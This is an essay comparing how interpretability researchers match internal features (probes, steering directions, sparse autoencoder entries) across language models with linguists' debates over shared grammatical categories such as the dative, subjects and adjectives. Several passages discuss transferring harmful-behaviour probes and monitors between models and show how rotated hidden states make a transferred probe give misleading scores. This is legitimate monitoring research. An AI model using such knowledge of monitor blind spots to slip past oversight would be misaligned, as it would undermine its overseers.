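# Comparing internal features across AI models without assuming shared categories

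## Features inside models and categories inside languages

A large language model is a program that predicts text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what those numbers represent. They often say that a model has an internal feature for some property of its input, such as past tense or falsehood, and then that a second model has the same feature. Some build a detector on one model and use it to monitor another. Linguists have debated a similar step for about a century. The noun, the subject and the dative case may be categories that many languages share, or they may be tools that linguists use to compare languages whose grammars each have their own categories.

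### Reading and changing hidden states

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, a few hundred in the smallest models and several thousand in larger ones. This list is the hidden state, h. It is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is an arrow in that space. We calculate how far a hidden state lies along a direction w by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which is written as w · h.

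Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, according to which models encode many high-level concepts as directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives gender, tense, sentiment and honesty as examples. One way to look for such a direction is to train a probe, a classifier that reads a property from the hidden state. A researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, say safe and unsafe, stores the hidden states and fits the weights w and a constant b so that

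p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the unsafe texts and near 0 for the safe ones. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a probe of this form to flag harmful behaviour by AI agents.

A good probe score shows that information about a concept can be read from a model's hidden states, but the model may not use that information. Researchers usually check this by steering, which means adding a direction d to the hidden state h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to compute d, called the difference in means, which is the average hidden state over prompts that express the concept minus the average over prompts that do not. If adding d shifts the model's output towards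 the concept, the direction has some causal influence on behaviour.

Probes and steering directions of this kind start from a property that a person has picked. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the hidden states alone. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained, the reconstruction ĥ is

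ĥ = D · TopK(E · h + e) + c

The encoder matrix E scores the hidden state against every dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder matrix D adds up the corresponding directions, each weighted by its score (e and c are constants). Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which an entry scores high and labels the entry, for example "adverbs of frequency". Entries can also be used for steering, with or without labels. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) picks entries that are much more active on texts showing some behaviour than on neutral texts, and builds a direction from them.

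The dictionary also depends on the random weights the SAE starts with. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using the same data but different random starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up the space, but should not be taken as the complete list of features the model "truly" uses. So what counts as one feature is somewhat uncertain even within a single model.

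*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word "feature" for single neurons, directions, SAE dictionary entries and the parts of circuits (small subnetworks that produce a behaviour). So in what follows, "feature" means a direction or unit inside one model that responds to some recognisable property of the input.

### Why one model's axes mean nothing in another

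Suppose that model A has hidden states of just two numbers. The first is 2 when a text is about the past and 0 when it is about the present. The second is 2 when the text is formal and 0 when it is casual. A probe for the past needs only the first number, so its direction is (1, 0). Model B has the same hidden states rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so each point (x, y) in model A becomes (−y, x) in model B.

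| Text | State in A | State in B | A's probe on A | A's probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past, formal | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| past, casual | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| present, formal | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| present, casual | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

B still has all the information. Its second number now shows whether a text is about the past, and a probe with direction (0, 1) reads it perfectly. But A's probe, applied to B unchanged, sorts texts by formality. Its scores still look tidy, which is arguably worse than noise. Rotating the probe along with the space fixes this, because (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h for any rotation R.

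B can also behave exactly as A does. Suppose a layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear step, and multiplies the result by W_out. If we rotate the hidden state by Q, we can replace W_in with W_in·Qᵀ and W_out with Q·W_out. Since QᵀQ cancels, the nonlinear step receives the same numbers as before, and the layer's output is in the rotated frame, ready for the next layer. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on running models with low-precision numbers, relies on a general theorem about transformers, the standard design for language models: rotating the states between a transformer's blocks and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. This works because RMSNorm, a common step that rescales the hidden state, only divides by the vector's length, which rotation does not change. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the entries. As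 *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out one direction, and so it rules out arbitrary rotations.

Two models could therefore write exactly the same text even though probes built for one fail on the other. Something close to this seems to happen in ordinary training. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, each trained from a different random starting point. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's hidden states worse than always guessing their average would. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two copies on one batch of text, and the same SAE came within 0.025 of its score on the copy it was trained on, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. These models are tiny and share the same design and training data, and McCann leaves models above 10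 billion parameters as an open test. Models from different developers often have hidden states of different lengths, which no rotation can connect, so researchers fit a more general transfer map.

### The dative in Russian, Finnish and Nivkh

Structuralist linguists similarly hold that a grammatical category gets its identity from the system around it. Haspelmath (2007) recounts in *Pre-established categories don't exist* that they took the Russian dative to differ in nature from the German one because each contrasts with a different set of other cases. A case is a form of the noun that shows its role in the sentence. In "Mary gave John the money", John is the recipient and the money is the theme, the thing that changes hands. Russian puts the recipient in a form that its grammars call the Dative. Finnish uses the Allative, whose ending also marks movement onto something.

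The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative are descriptive categories, each defined by the rules of one particular language. Many linguists capitalize them like proper names. If every category belongs to one language, it is not obvious how to compare categories across languages. In *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, the linguist Martin Haspelmath (2010) proposes using comparative concepts, which are definitions that an analyst creates for comparison and can apply to any language. His dative, written in lowercase, is a marker on words with functions that include coding the recipient of a physical transfer, provided that the language codes the theme differently.

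The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both meet this definition, despite their different names. The Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, does not, because it marks the person who is made to do something but not the recipient of "give". The Turkish Dative also marks the person made to do something, as Reiner (2021) notes in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, but it meets the definition because it marks recipients too. A category's name is therefore poor evidence of whether it meets the definition.

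A linguist can use the definition to test a general claim. Haspelmath's example is that in every language with both a dative and an accusative (roughly, the case of the direct object), the dative marker is at least as long as the accusative one. On his account, a comparative concept can be more or less useful but not right or wrong, and he has used more than one version of this one. His 2018 definition, in *How comparative concepts and descriptive linguistic categories are different*, requires only a marker on a noun phrase and includes the English preposition "to". The 2010 definition requires a morphological marker, which would presumably exclude a separate word like "to".

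Haspelmath rejects crosslinguistic categories, such as a dative that several languages share and that each contains an instance of. Many linguists believe in such categories, especially those in the generative school that follows Noam Chomsky, which holds that the categories belong to an inborn human capacity for language. They disagree with Haspelmath most sharply over grammatical subjects.

### Matching a definition or being a case of the same thing

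Haspelmath distinguishes matching a concept from instantiating a category. The Russian Dative matches the concept "dative", meaning that it meets the definition. It does not instantiate a category "dative", which would make it an instance of the same thing as the Finnish Allative. His reason in 2010 was that both forms have many more properties than the definition mentions.

That reason fails because everything has more properties than the concepts it falls under. Haspelmath is a typologist (a linguist who compares languages) even though he has many other properties. The linguist Östen Dahl pressed this objection, and in 2018 Haspelmath accepted it and gave a different reason. He now said that descriptive categories are defined by where words can occur in the constructions of one language, while comparative concepts are defined by meaning or sound, which do not depend on any one language.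 It makes no sense to ask whether Warlpiri, an Australian language, has the Latin Accusative, because the constructions of Latin define that category.

Reiner is not persuaded. She proposes that one category instantiates another if it has all of the other's properties and at least one more. By that test, the Russian and Finnish forms instantiate the dative, and comparative concepts are crosslinguistic categories under a new name.

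Reiner seems to be right about the word, but her definition guarantees only that the Russian Dative has the properties we had already checked. Haspelmath had something stronger in mind, which he explained best in *comparative concepts* (Haspelmath 2016), a message to a linguists' mailing list. He wrote that chemists expect the matter on a newly discovered planet to instantiate the known elements, because the elements are real constraints on what matter can be. The Pope, by contrast, merely matches some scholar's definition of "cleric", and another scholar might sooner group him with monarchs. The 2018 paper explains how this difference affects prediction. Someone who learns that an animal is a red fox can predict a great deal about it that nobody has yet observed, whereas someone who learns that geographers call a landform a mountain learns only that it meets their definition.

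So the useful thing to ask of any shared label is how much it lets us predict beyond the test that earned it.

### The same question about models

Suppose two teams train probes on the same list of true and false sentences, one on model A and one on model B, and both report a "truthfulness direction". Each direction separates those true sentences from those false ones because training selected it for that. The shared label might name one thing found in both models, or a definition that both directions happen to meet. If it names one thing, then what a researcher learns about the direction in A, such as which lies it misses or what steering along it does, should tend to hold in B without a fresh check. The universality claim, that separately trained models learn the same features, supports moving a monitor from one model to another only if findings carry over in this way.

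Nobody seems to have applied Haspelmath's distinction to comparisons between models before, so this is an argument by analogy and may fail where models differ from languages. The nearest precedent is *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025), which has no results yet. It proposes to train SAEs on monolingual models, run translations of the same sentences through them, and group the features that respond alike. A group would count as universal if it covered at least 50, 75 or 90% of the languages. Because the analyst picks the threshold, it is effectively a comparative concept, and meeting it would not by itself show that the grouped features are the same thing. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) raises a related worry about humans and machines. It assumes that the two have different concepts, and recommends coining new words rather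 than stretching existing ones.

Part of the analogy is close. In *Comparative Concepts*, Croft treats a category such as the English Adjective as a historical individual, meaning that it arose at some point, speakers pass it on, and it will eventually disappear. Similarly, a feature inside a model came out of one training run and exists in one set of weights.

Most of these differences make comparison easier for people who study models than for linguists. Researchers can give two models identical text, while linguists have to use translations, or pictures and video clips that speakers describe. Researchers can also read every number inside a model, but no linguist has direct access to the grammar in a speaker's head. Reading the numbers is not enough to understand them, though. McCann could assign every weight a function in a model of about 104,000 parameters, but models in everyday use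 are many thousands of times larger. Researchers can also intervene, by steering or by switching a component off, then check whether the same change has the same effect in both models.

The last difference is that language models usually have causes in common. Haspelmath denies that a label supports predictions from one language to another, partly because the categories of unrelated languages have no causal connection unless the languages have been in contact. Developers of language models, however, use similar designs and overlapping text from the internet, and sometimes train one model on another's output. A common cause makes it safe to generalise from one fox to another, so the universality claim is initially more plausible for models than the corresponding claim is for languages.

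## Whether every language has subjects

In English, the subject of a sentence usually stands before the verb, the verb agrees with it, and a pronoun used as the subject has the form "she" rather than "her". According to LaPolla's *Grammatical Relations* (2023), linguists before the mid-1970s commonly assumed that every language has subjects, although they never agreed on what a subject is. When linguists looked for subjects in languages such as Basque, Tagalog and Nepali, they found that the signs that go together in English did not all mark the same phrase. The subject has been a standard test case for shared categories ever since.

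### S, A and O in English, Basque and Dyirbal

A comparison of subjects cannot start from the word "subject" without assuming the answer, so linguists start from a verb's arguments, which are the participants it calls for. "Arrive" has one argument and "see" has two. Bickel (2010), in *Grammatical relations typology*, uses three labels that go back to the linguists Bernard Comrie and R. M. W. Dixon:

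- S is the only argument of an intransitive verb, such as "the man" in "the man arrived".
- A is the more agent-like argument of a transitive verb, such as "the man" in "the man saw the boy".
- O is the other argument of a transitive verb, here "the boy".

A clause never contains S together with A or O, so S can share its form with either of them without causing confusion. English pronouns give S the same form as A. We say "he arrived" and "he saw him". Linguists call this accusative alignment. Basque, which people speak on both sides of the western Pyrenees, gives S the same form as O:

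| Basque | Word for word | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| gizon-a etorri da | man-the come is | The man has come. |
| gizon-a-k mutil-a ikusi du | man-the-ERG boy-the seen has | The man has seen the boy. |

The ending *-k*, called the ergative (ERG), appears only on A. The words for the man who comes and the boy who is seen both lack it. This pattern is called ergative alignment.

If case endings identified the subject, the boy would be the subject of the second sentence. Few linguists accept this analysis, because other Basque constructions work as they do in English. In the Basque for "the man wants to come" and "the man wants to see the boy", the participant left unspoken is the one who comes or the one who sees, so this construction groups S with A. In 1976 Stephen Anderson argued from such facts that most languages with ergative case have much the same subjects as English, despite their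 different case endings.

Dyirbal, an Australian language, is harder to explain in this way. LaPolla compares how Dyirbal and English join two clauses. In English, "the man saw the dog and went downhill" has to mean that the man went downhill. The corresponding Dyirbal sentence, *balan guda baŋgul yara-ŋgu bura-n buŋa-n* (roughly "dog man-ERG saw went-downhill"), can only mean that the dog did. Dyirbal therefore groups S with O when combining sentences as well as in its endings. A speaker who means that the man did both has to use a special verb form, the antipassive, which turns A into S. English uses the passive for the opposite problem. In "the money was handed to Jim but not seen again", the passive turns the money into S so that the second clause can be about it.

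### The Tagalog ang-phrase

Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, fits neither pattern. A clause normally has one phrase introduced by the word *ang*, and the form of the verb shows what role that phrase has in the event.

| Tagalog | Word for word | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Bumili ang lalaki ng isda. | bought ANG man NG fish | The man bought fish. |
| Binili ng lalaki ang isda. | bought NG man ANG fish | The man bought the fish. |
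| Binilhan ng lalaki ng isda ang tindahan. | bought NG man NG fish ANG store | The man bought fish at the store. |

With an intransitive verb, *ang* marks S, as in *dumating ang lalaki*, "the man arrived". Tagalog therefore marks S and A alike when the verb is *bumili*, as English does, and S and O alike when it is *binili*, as Basque does. With *binilhan*, *ang* marks the store, which is neither A nor O.

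None of the Tagalog forms is the default, so LaPolla rejects treating *bumili* as the basic form and the others as passives. An English passive, by contrast, makes the clause intransitive and departs from the ordinary active form. Almost anything involved in the event can be the *ang*-phrase, and speakers choose according to what the clause is about and, usually, whether the hearer can identify it.

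The grammar of longer sentences does not settle the matter either. A Tagalog relative clause can only modify the noun that would be its *ang*-phrase, so "the fish that the man bought" requires *binili*, not *bumili*. Across languages, subjects are the easiest arguments to form relative clauses on, which suggests that the *ang*-phrase is the subject. Reflexives are evidence against this, because in Tagalog they refer back to the actor, whichever phrase has *ang*. In *sinaktan ng babae ang sarili niya*, "the woman hurt herself", the *ang*-phrase is "herself" and the actor, "the woman", is in the *ng*-phrase.

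### Keenan's list of subject properties

To settle such cases, Edward Keenan in 1976 listed more than thirty properties that subjects tend to have and proposed that the subject of a basic sentence is the noun phrase with the most of them. The properties concern form (such as position, case and verb agreement), behaviour (such as whether a reflexive can refer back to the phrase) and meaning (such as whether the phrase names the agent). No single property is required, so a language without verb agreement can still have subjects.

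The totals depend on how the list of properties is divided. If we score "Binili ng lalaki ang isda" on four properties, the fish and the man get two each. The fish has the same marking as S and can be the topic of a relative clause, while the man is the agent and can be the antecedent of a reflexive. But Tagalog forms the question "what did the man buy?" with a construction that has the same restriction as relative clauses. If we count questions as a separate property, the fish has three properties and the man has two. If we treat questions and relative clauses as one property, they are still tied, and no fact about Tagalog determines which count is right.

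Haspelmath makes this objection about grammatical categories in general. The tests are specific to particular languages, many languages lack some of them, and there is no principled way to decide which ones count. Linguists therefore tend to pick the tests that give the result they favour, which William Croft called "opportunistic". Haspelmath also complains that Keenan drew his list from a few languages he knew well, rather than from evidence about which properties occur together. A larger survey could fix that, but the problem of how to weight the properties would remain unless the survey found that they cluster.

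Haspelmath had himself used Keenan's definition three years earlier, in *Are categories universal?* (Haspelmath 2007). His list of comparative concepts there defined the subject as the argument with the most subject properties, and he used this definition to state Joseph Greenberg's generalisation that subjects normally precede objects. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a comparative concept only has to be useful. As Haspelmath pointed out, linguists can identify "subjects" by Keenan's list even if no language has a subject category. The problem of weighting matters to someone who thinks the highest-scoring phrase is the same thing in every language.

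### Two answers within Nepali

Bickel uses two short Nepali sentences to show that a language need not have a single way of grouping its arguments. So far we have assumed that each language does, even if Tagalog's is hard to find.

| Nepali | Word for word | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| ma ga-ẽ | I went-1SG | I went. |
| mai-le timro ghar dekh-ẽ | I-ERG your house saw-1SG | I saw your house. |

Both verbs end in *-ẽ*, which shows that the first person singular (1SG) went or saw, so agreement groups S with A. But case groups S with O, because "I" is plain *ma* with "went" and ergative *maile* with "saw", while "your house" is plain, like *ma*. Bickel asks what we gain by calling "I" the subject of both sentences because the verb agrees with it, beyond a new name for "the argument that the verb agrees with". We would also have to explain why we trusted agreement over case.

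Nepali case does not group S, A and O in a single way either. If O is a person, it takes the dative ending *-lāi*, as in *maile Prembahādur-lāi dekhẽ*, "I saw Prem Bahadur". S, A and O then have three different forms. Outside the past tense, A usually has no ergative ending, so in "my friend is eating dumplings" A has the same plain form as S. But an inanimate A tends to keep the ending, as in the Nepali for "smoking harms others".

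Bickel concludes that an argument has a grammatical relation to a particular construction, such as agreement or case marking, and not to the clause as a whole. On this view, a relation is the set of arguments that a construction treats alike, and one argument can belong to several such sets. In many languages, including Nepali, agreement treats S and A alike while case separates them, but very few languages do the reverse. Defining relations this way lets linguists ask why, which would be hard if they treated agreement and case only as tests for the subject.

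English is not entirely uniform either. In LaPolla's example "he left this form for you to sign", the form is the O of "left" and the understood O of "sign", so the construction links two objects. The construction in "the man saw the dog and went downhill" links two subjects. LaPolla also argues that Mandarin and Riau Indonesian have no constructions that restrict an argument's role in this way, and therefore no grammatical relations. Many specialists would dispute this for Mandarin.

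Comparing features between models carries a similar risk. Researchers may identify a feature both by probing and by steering. Suppose one direction passes both tests in model A, but in model B the best direction for probing differs from the best direction for steering. Model B would then have no single counterpart to A's feature, much as Nepali seems to have no single counterpart to the English Subject.

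### Why similar relations keep appearing

Nepali agreement and English agreement still pick out the same arguments, and this pattern is too common to be an accident. In *Are grammatical relations universal?* (1997), the linguist Matthew Dryer argued that we can explain such similarities without supposing that the languages share a category. People everywhere use language for similar purposes, and this pushes grammars in similar directions. For subjects, the usual suggestion is that speakers mostly talk about people, who are also usually the ones who act. Constructions that favour agents and topics would then be useful in any language.

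Dryer also thinks that the fuzziness of Keenan's subject comes from comparing languages. He notes that grammatical relations are usually quite clear-cut within one language. They seem fuzzy only when we try to fit many languages under one definition.

Dryer's *Descriptive Theories, Explanatory Theories, and Basic Linguistic Theory* explains how a pressure can shape a grammar by acting on language change, without being part of the grammar itself. His example is the English preposition "in front of", which developed from the noun "front". English put the possessor after the noun, as in "the front of the house", so when "in front of" became fixed it stood before its object. In Ngiti, a language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the possessor comes first, so a word for "behind" that developed from the noun for "back" stands after its object. This helps explain why the order of noun and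 possessor tends to match the order of preposition and object across languages. Children learning English only have to learn where "in front of" goes, not why, and they need no category in common with children learning Ngiti.

If subjects arose in this way, they would be like octopus eyes and human eyes, which evolved separately to do the same job. But a functional explanation does not rule out a shared category. Human hearts and dog hearts also do the same job, and they are the same organ, inherited from a common ancestor. Frederick Newmeyer, who defends generative grammar, similarly compares grammar to chess and to the organs of the body in *Generative Grammar and Functional Explanation*. Both have their own internal structure, even though their purpose partly explains it. According to Dryer's review of his 2005 book, Newmeyer even agrees that functional pressures generally explain the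 patterns typologists find. So Newmeyer and Dryer disagree much less about why languages resemble each other than about what speakers have in their heads.

### The exchange between Newmeyer and Haspelmath

Newmeyer had already argued in 2007 that comparison needs formal categories, which are defined by grammar rather than by meaning alone. For instance, typologists generalise about negative auxiliaries (verb-like words for "not") as opposed to negative particles. Both mean "not", so a definition based only on meaning could not distinguish them. Haspelmath accepted that meaning is not enough, but replied that comparative concepts can also mention form, provided the formal terms apply to any language.

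Haspelmath's 2010 paper included the generalisation that if a language uses reflexive pronouns for a possessor that refers back to the subject, it also uses them for a direct object that does so. English uses them for the direct object ("she saw herself") but not for the possessor ("she saw herself's son"). The paper defined "reflexive pronoun" carefully but did not define "subject". Newmeyer (2010) objected in his reply, *On comparative concepts and descriptive categories*, that Haspelmath was relying on the kind of category he rejected, and that comparison could not do without it.

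Haspelmath answered in the same issue of the journal that "subject" in such a claim can mean the agent (A) of a simple transitive clause. This is narrower than the English Subject, which also includes S ("**she** arrived") and the undergoer in a passive, as in Bickel's example "**Sue** was killed by the shark". It also differs from the Tagalog *ang*-phrase, which can be the fish or the store. But it is enough for the claim about reflexives, because a clause with a direct object is transitive and so has an A for the reflexive to refer back to.

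This seems to answer the objection that Haspelmath needs a shared subject category. But someone who merely sees something is not obviously an agent, and "simple" and "transitive" need definitions of their own. Haspelmath would define these terms with further comparative concepts. It may not be possible to complete every such definition, but typologists have done a great deal with incomplete ones. Haspelmath notes that almost all the large comparisons of the preceding two decades, including nearly every chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, used comparative concepts.

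He takes this success as support for his whole position, but it supports only part of it. It shows that linguists can compare languages without first finding shared categories, which counts against Newmeyer's earlier view that formal analysis has to come before typology. It does not show that shared categories are absent. Matthew Dryer separates the two questions in *Structural congruence* (2016), a message to a linguists' mailing list. He classifies languages by whether the verb comes before the object in actual usage, and says that the grammars of the languages he puts in one class have nothing in common. But he regards this as an empirical finding, and thinks other linguists should not assume an answer in advance.

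### The generative case for a shared subject

Generative linguists can reply to most of these objections by denying that the tests define the subject. Doctors once recognised measles by its rash and fever, and some patients had only one of the two. It was still one disease, because a virus caused the symptoms. Haspelmath describes generative linguists as treating categories as natural kinds, which researchers can discover without having to define them first. On this view, agreement, case and reflexives are symptoms of a position in the sentence's underlying structure. Newmeyer proposed in 1998 that the subject is the element that starts in the highest argument position inside the verb phrase, the part of the sentence built around the verb.

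Tagalog looks much less chaotic if a sentence has two subject positions. Many generative linguists think that an English subject starts in a low position, near the verb, and then moves to a higher one at the front. In "the children have all left", the word "all" belongs with "the children" but stands next to the verb, where they suppose "the children" began. Eithne Guilfoyle, Henrietta Hung and Lisa Travis argued in 1992 that in Tagalog and related languages two different phrases can fill these positions, with the actor in the low one and the *ang*-phrase in the high one. If reflexives depend on the low position and relative clauses on the high one, the tests should disagree in the way they do. On this analysis, the distinction is harder to see in English because one phrase moves through both positions.

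This theory is much better than a list of thirty properties because it predicts which properties of English subjects should still occur together in languages that separate some of them. It can also accommodate Basque, since noun endings need not directly reflect the underlying positions. But a linguist can add another position whenever a new language does not fit, and Haspelmath objects that such abstract analyses are very hard to test.

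Functionalists can also explain the Tagalog split. Paul Schachter suggested in 1976 that reflexives go with the actor because they concern who does what, and that relative clauses go with the *ang*-phrase because they concern what is being talked about. So the split does not favour either side. Better evidence for a shared structure would come from properties with no obvious link to acting or to being the topic. Schachter reported one possible example, the Tagalog word *lahat* ("all"), which can stand apart from its noun phrase only if that phrase is the *ang*-phrase. If odd details like this one occurred with the same other properties in many unrelated languages, functional pressures would have trouble explaining the pattern. If they grouped differently in each language, or if usefulness predicted every cluster, there would be little left for a shared subject to explain.

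Some generative linguists say that evidence about variation across languages cannot count against their categories, because the categories are inborn. Haspelmath replies that linguists cannot inspect mental grammars, so they have to justify an inborn subject category with the same tests as any other. This seems right. He adds that if linguists cannot find consistent criteria for subjects, children can hardly learn them. This argument is weaker, since a child born with the category might also be born with a way of recognizing it, such as a tendency to assume that agents are subjects.

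Haspelmath would take shared categories more seriously if linguists working from different starting points were gradually agreeing on what they are, as they should if languages chose from a limited set. He finds no such agreement, and says Newmeyer himself conceded in work from 2004 and 2005 that the picture had not become clearer. He also allows that learners of different languages might arrive at the same categories without any inborn set, because those categories are so useful.

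## Whether nouns and adjectives are the same kind of thing in every language

Nouns, verbs and adjectives look like safer candidates for shared categories than grammatical subjects do, because people everywhere talk about things, what they are like and what they do. Even Haspelmath includes the noun and the verb in a core of phenomena that tend to be quite similar across languages. Adjectives are weaker candidates, because in many languages the words for "tall" or "good" behave much like verbs.

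### "Tall" and "walk" in Lao

English speakers say "I will walk" but "I will be tall", because "tall" needs the verb "be". Lao, the main language of Laos, treats the two words alike:

| English | Lao, word for word |
|---|---|
| I will walk. | I will walk |
| I will be tall. | I will tall |
| I don't walk. | I not walk |
| I am not tall. | I not tall |
| the person who walks | person that walk |
| the person who is tall | person that tall |

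*Adjectives in Lao* (Enfield, 2004) gives these examples and several more tests that both words pass. A Lao speaker can answer "Is he tall?" with just "tall", as they can answer "Did you meet him?" with just "meet". Nouns fail these tests. "That monk person Phiin-District" is a grammatical Lao sentence meaning that the monk was from Phiin District, but speakers cannot put "not" or "will" in front of "person".

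Enfield therefore counts the Lao words for properties as verbs, but they form a distinct group of hundreds within that class. Speakers can turn *suung*, "tall", into *sung-suung*, "tallish", but they cannot change "run" in this way. They can also say "I tall more-than you" but not "I walk more-than you". They can compare how much two people walk, but only by adding the word "much". So Lao has adjectives, and they are a type of verb.

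It is less clear whether calling Lao adjectives "a type of verb" rather than "a separate class" states a fact about Lao. *Adjectives in Thai*, which deals with a close relative of Lao, objects that linguists have no universal criteria for choosing between such classifications. Haspelmath, in *Word-class universals and language-particular analysis*, gives an example from Godoberi, a language of the Caucasus. About a third of its verbs and adjectives begin with a gender marker. Dividing the words by this marker groups "sell" with "young" and "tear" with "greedy", while dividing them by tense groups "sell" with "tear" and "young" with "greedy". A grammar of Godoberi could treat either division as the main one, but linguists choose tense because it gives them the familiar verbs and adjectives.

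### Meeting the definition of "adjective"

Linguists can use a comparative concept to compare adjectives without settling whether they are the same kind of thing in every language. Greenberg claimed that if a language normally puts the verb last and the possessor after the noun, then it also puts the adjective after the noun. To test this, we have to be able to find the adjectives in any language, whatever word classes its grammar has. Haspelmath defines an adjective as a lexeme (roughly, a dictionary word) that denotes a descriptive property and that speakers can use to narrow down what a noun refers to. "Size" does not qualify, because it names a property but speakers do not normally use it to modify a noun.

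*Suung* meets this definition because Lao speakers say "person tall" for "the tall person". The Lao word for "bark" doesn't meet it because it denotes an action, even though it narrows down the noun in "dog bark", meaning "barking dog". So *suung* is, without contradiction, both a Verb in the grammar of Lao and an adjective for the purposes of Greenberg's claim. Enfield, the expert on Lao, also sees adjectives in the language, though he identifies them by tests specific to Lao, although Haspelmath cites Lao as a case where a typologist sees adjectives and the expert sees something else.

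Haspelmath's definition also groups words that Lao grammar separates. The Lao word for "black" is a Verb, and speakers can say "that car not black". But one Lao word for "blue" is the noun for "sky", and to deny that a car is blue using that word, speakers have to say something like "that car not be colour sky". Both words describe a property and can help to pick out a car, so both are presumably adjectives under the definition.

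So far the definition has only sorted words we already knew about. Haspelmath thinks a general label can do no more than this in describing a particular language, and his 2018 paper calls the belief that it can the "general category fallacy". Learning that the Spanish noun *nariz* ("nose") is Feminine tells us that it goes with *una* and not *un*, because Feminine is a category of Spanish. He contrasts this with Chamorro, a language of Guam and the neighbouring islands. An older grammar puts Chamorro words such as "big" in "Class II", with other words that take a certain kind of pronoun as subject. In 2012 Sandra Chung used two less prominent constructions to argue that words like "big" are adjectives. Haspelmath points out that this led to no further discoveries about their properties.

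### Whether Salish languages have nouns and verbs

Lillooet, a Salish language of British Columbia, seems to go further than Lao and treat all three classes alike:

| English | Lillooet, word for word |
|---|---|
| The chief is a woman. | woman the chief |
| The chief is smart. | smart the chief |
| The chief arrived. | arrived the chief |

Speakers can also reverse the order and say "chief the smart", meaning "the smart one is a chief". Because of such patterns, some linguists concluded that Salish languages do not distinguish nouns from verbs. Davis, in *Going Radical in Salish*, calls this a "Zombie Hypothesis" because it survives in textbooks even though specialists have discredited it.

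Some of his evidence comes from Halkomelem, a related language. Its verbs have an imperfective form, roughly for an action in progress, and its nouns and adjectives do not. To make an imperfective verb plural, speakers form the imperfective first and then make it plural. If roots had no class until after plural and diminutive ("little") marking, the plural of an imperfective verb should instead contain the ordinary plural. Diminutives are even clearer evidence against this view. "Little hand" comes straight from the root for "hand", while the diminutive of "sew" comes from its imperfective, so "sew" must already be a verb when the diminutive applies.

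Davis, Carrie Gillon and Lisa Matthewson asked in 2014 whether all languages distinguish nouns from verbs. According to Dryer, in *Competing Methods for Uncovering Linguistic Diversity*, they argued that fieldwork guided by hypotheses gives a better picture of linguistic diversity than reading existing grammars. Haspelmath thinks their question about nouns and verbs has no answer, because nothing limits what may count as a distinction. A full description of any language probably needs many hundreds of word classes, so anyone who keeps looking for a difference between two groups of words will find one.

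This is a good objection to the prediction that some test will separate nouns from verbs. Correctly naming the test in advance would be much harder. But Davis has clearly refuted the claim that Salish languages make no distinction. The Halkomelem split also follows meaning, because the words with an imperfective are words for events, whereas the gender markers of Godoberi do not depend on this kind of meaning. This does not establish whether the Halkomelem distinction is the same one that English makes.

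### Tense on nouns in Guaraní

Linguists have also disagreed about the claim that only verbs take tense markers in every language. Guaraní, a major language of Paraguay, looks like a counterexample because its nouns can take endings that work roughly like "former" and "future" in English. Haspelmath traces the disagreement to two definitions.

Rachel Nordlinger and Louisa Sadler count a marker as tense if it affects the temporal interpretation of the word it attaches to. The Guaraní endings do this, so the universal claim is false. Judith Tonhauser sets five conditions. A tense marker has to

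- belong to a grammatical paradigm, meaning a set of forms such as past and present;
- be available whatever the word it attaches to means;
- relate the time of that word to the time of speech or to another time in the context;
- not express a change of state;
- be able to get its time from earlier in the conversation, as "he" gets its referent.

The word "former" shows why the condition about change matters. A former priest has stopped being a priest, but "he was a priest" can be true of someone who still is one. Tonhauser concludes that Guaraní has no tense on nouns, so the universal claim may well be true.

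Haspelmath says that the two sides are arguing about which definition is more useful, and that both are useful. The broad one drew attention to many phenomena that linguists had overlooked, and the narrow one lets us keep a strong generalisation. This removes the contradiction, because "Guaraní nouns have tense" and "Guaraní nouns do not have tense" are both true if we replace "tense" with what each side meant by it.

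But it doesn't explain why one definition should be more useful than another, which is not just a matter of taste. If markers that met four of Tonhauser's conditions nearly always met the fifth as well, and never turned up on nouns, that would be a discovery about languages. If the five conditions varied independently, her definition would do little more than exclude Guaraní. Nordlinger and Sadler asked how linguists should decide whether to set up a new category for an unfamiliar phenomenon or stretch an old one. Haspelmath calls this unanswerable for anyone who believes in crosslinguistic categories, but evidence about which properties occur together could answer it.

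### Green, grue and the next language

Philosophers have a more extreme version of this problem. *Again With the Grue!* (Roberts 2014) distinguishes two problems about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to new ones. David Hume's problem is what reason we have to expect observed patterns to continue. Nelson Goodman's newer problem is which patterns we should expect to continue.

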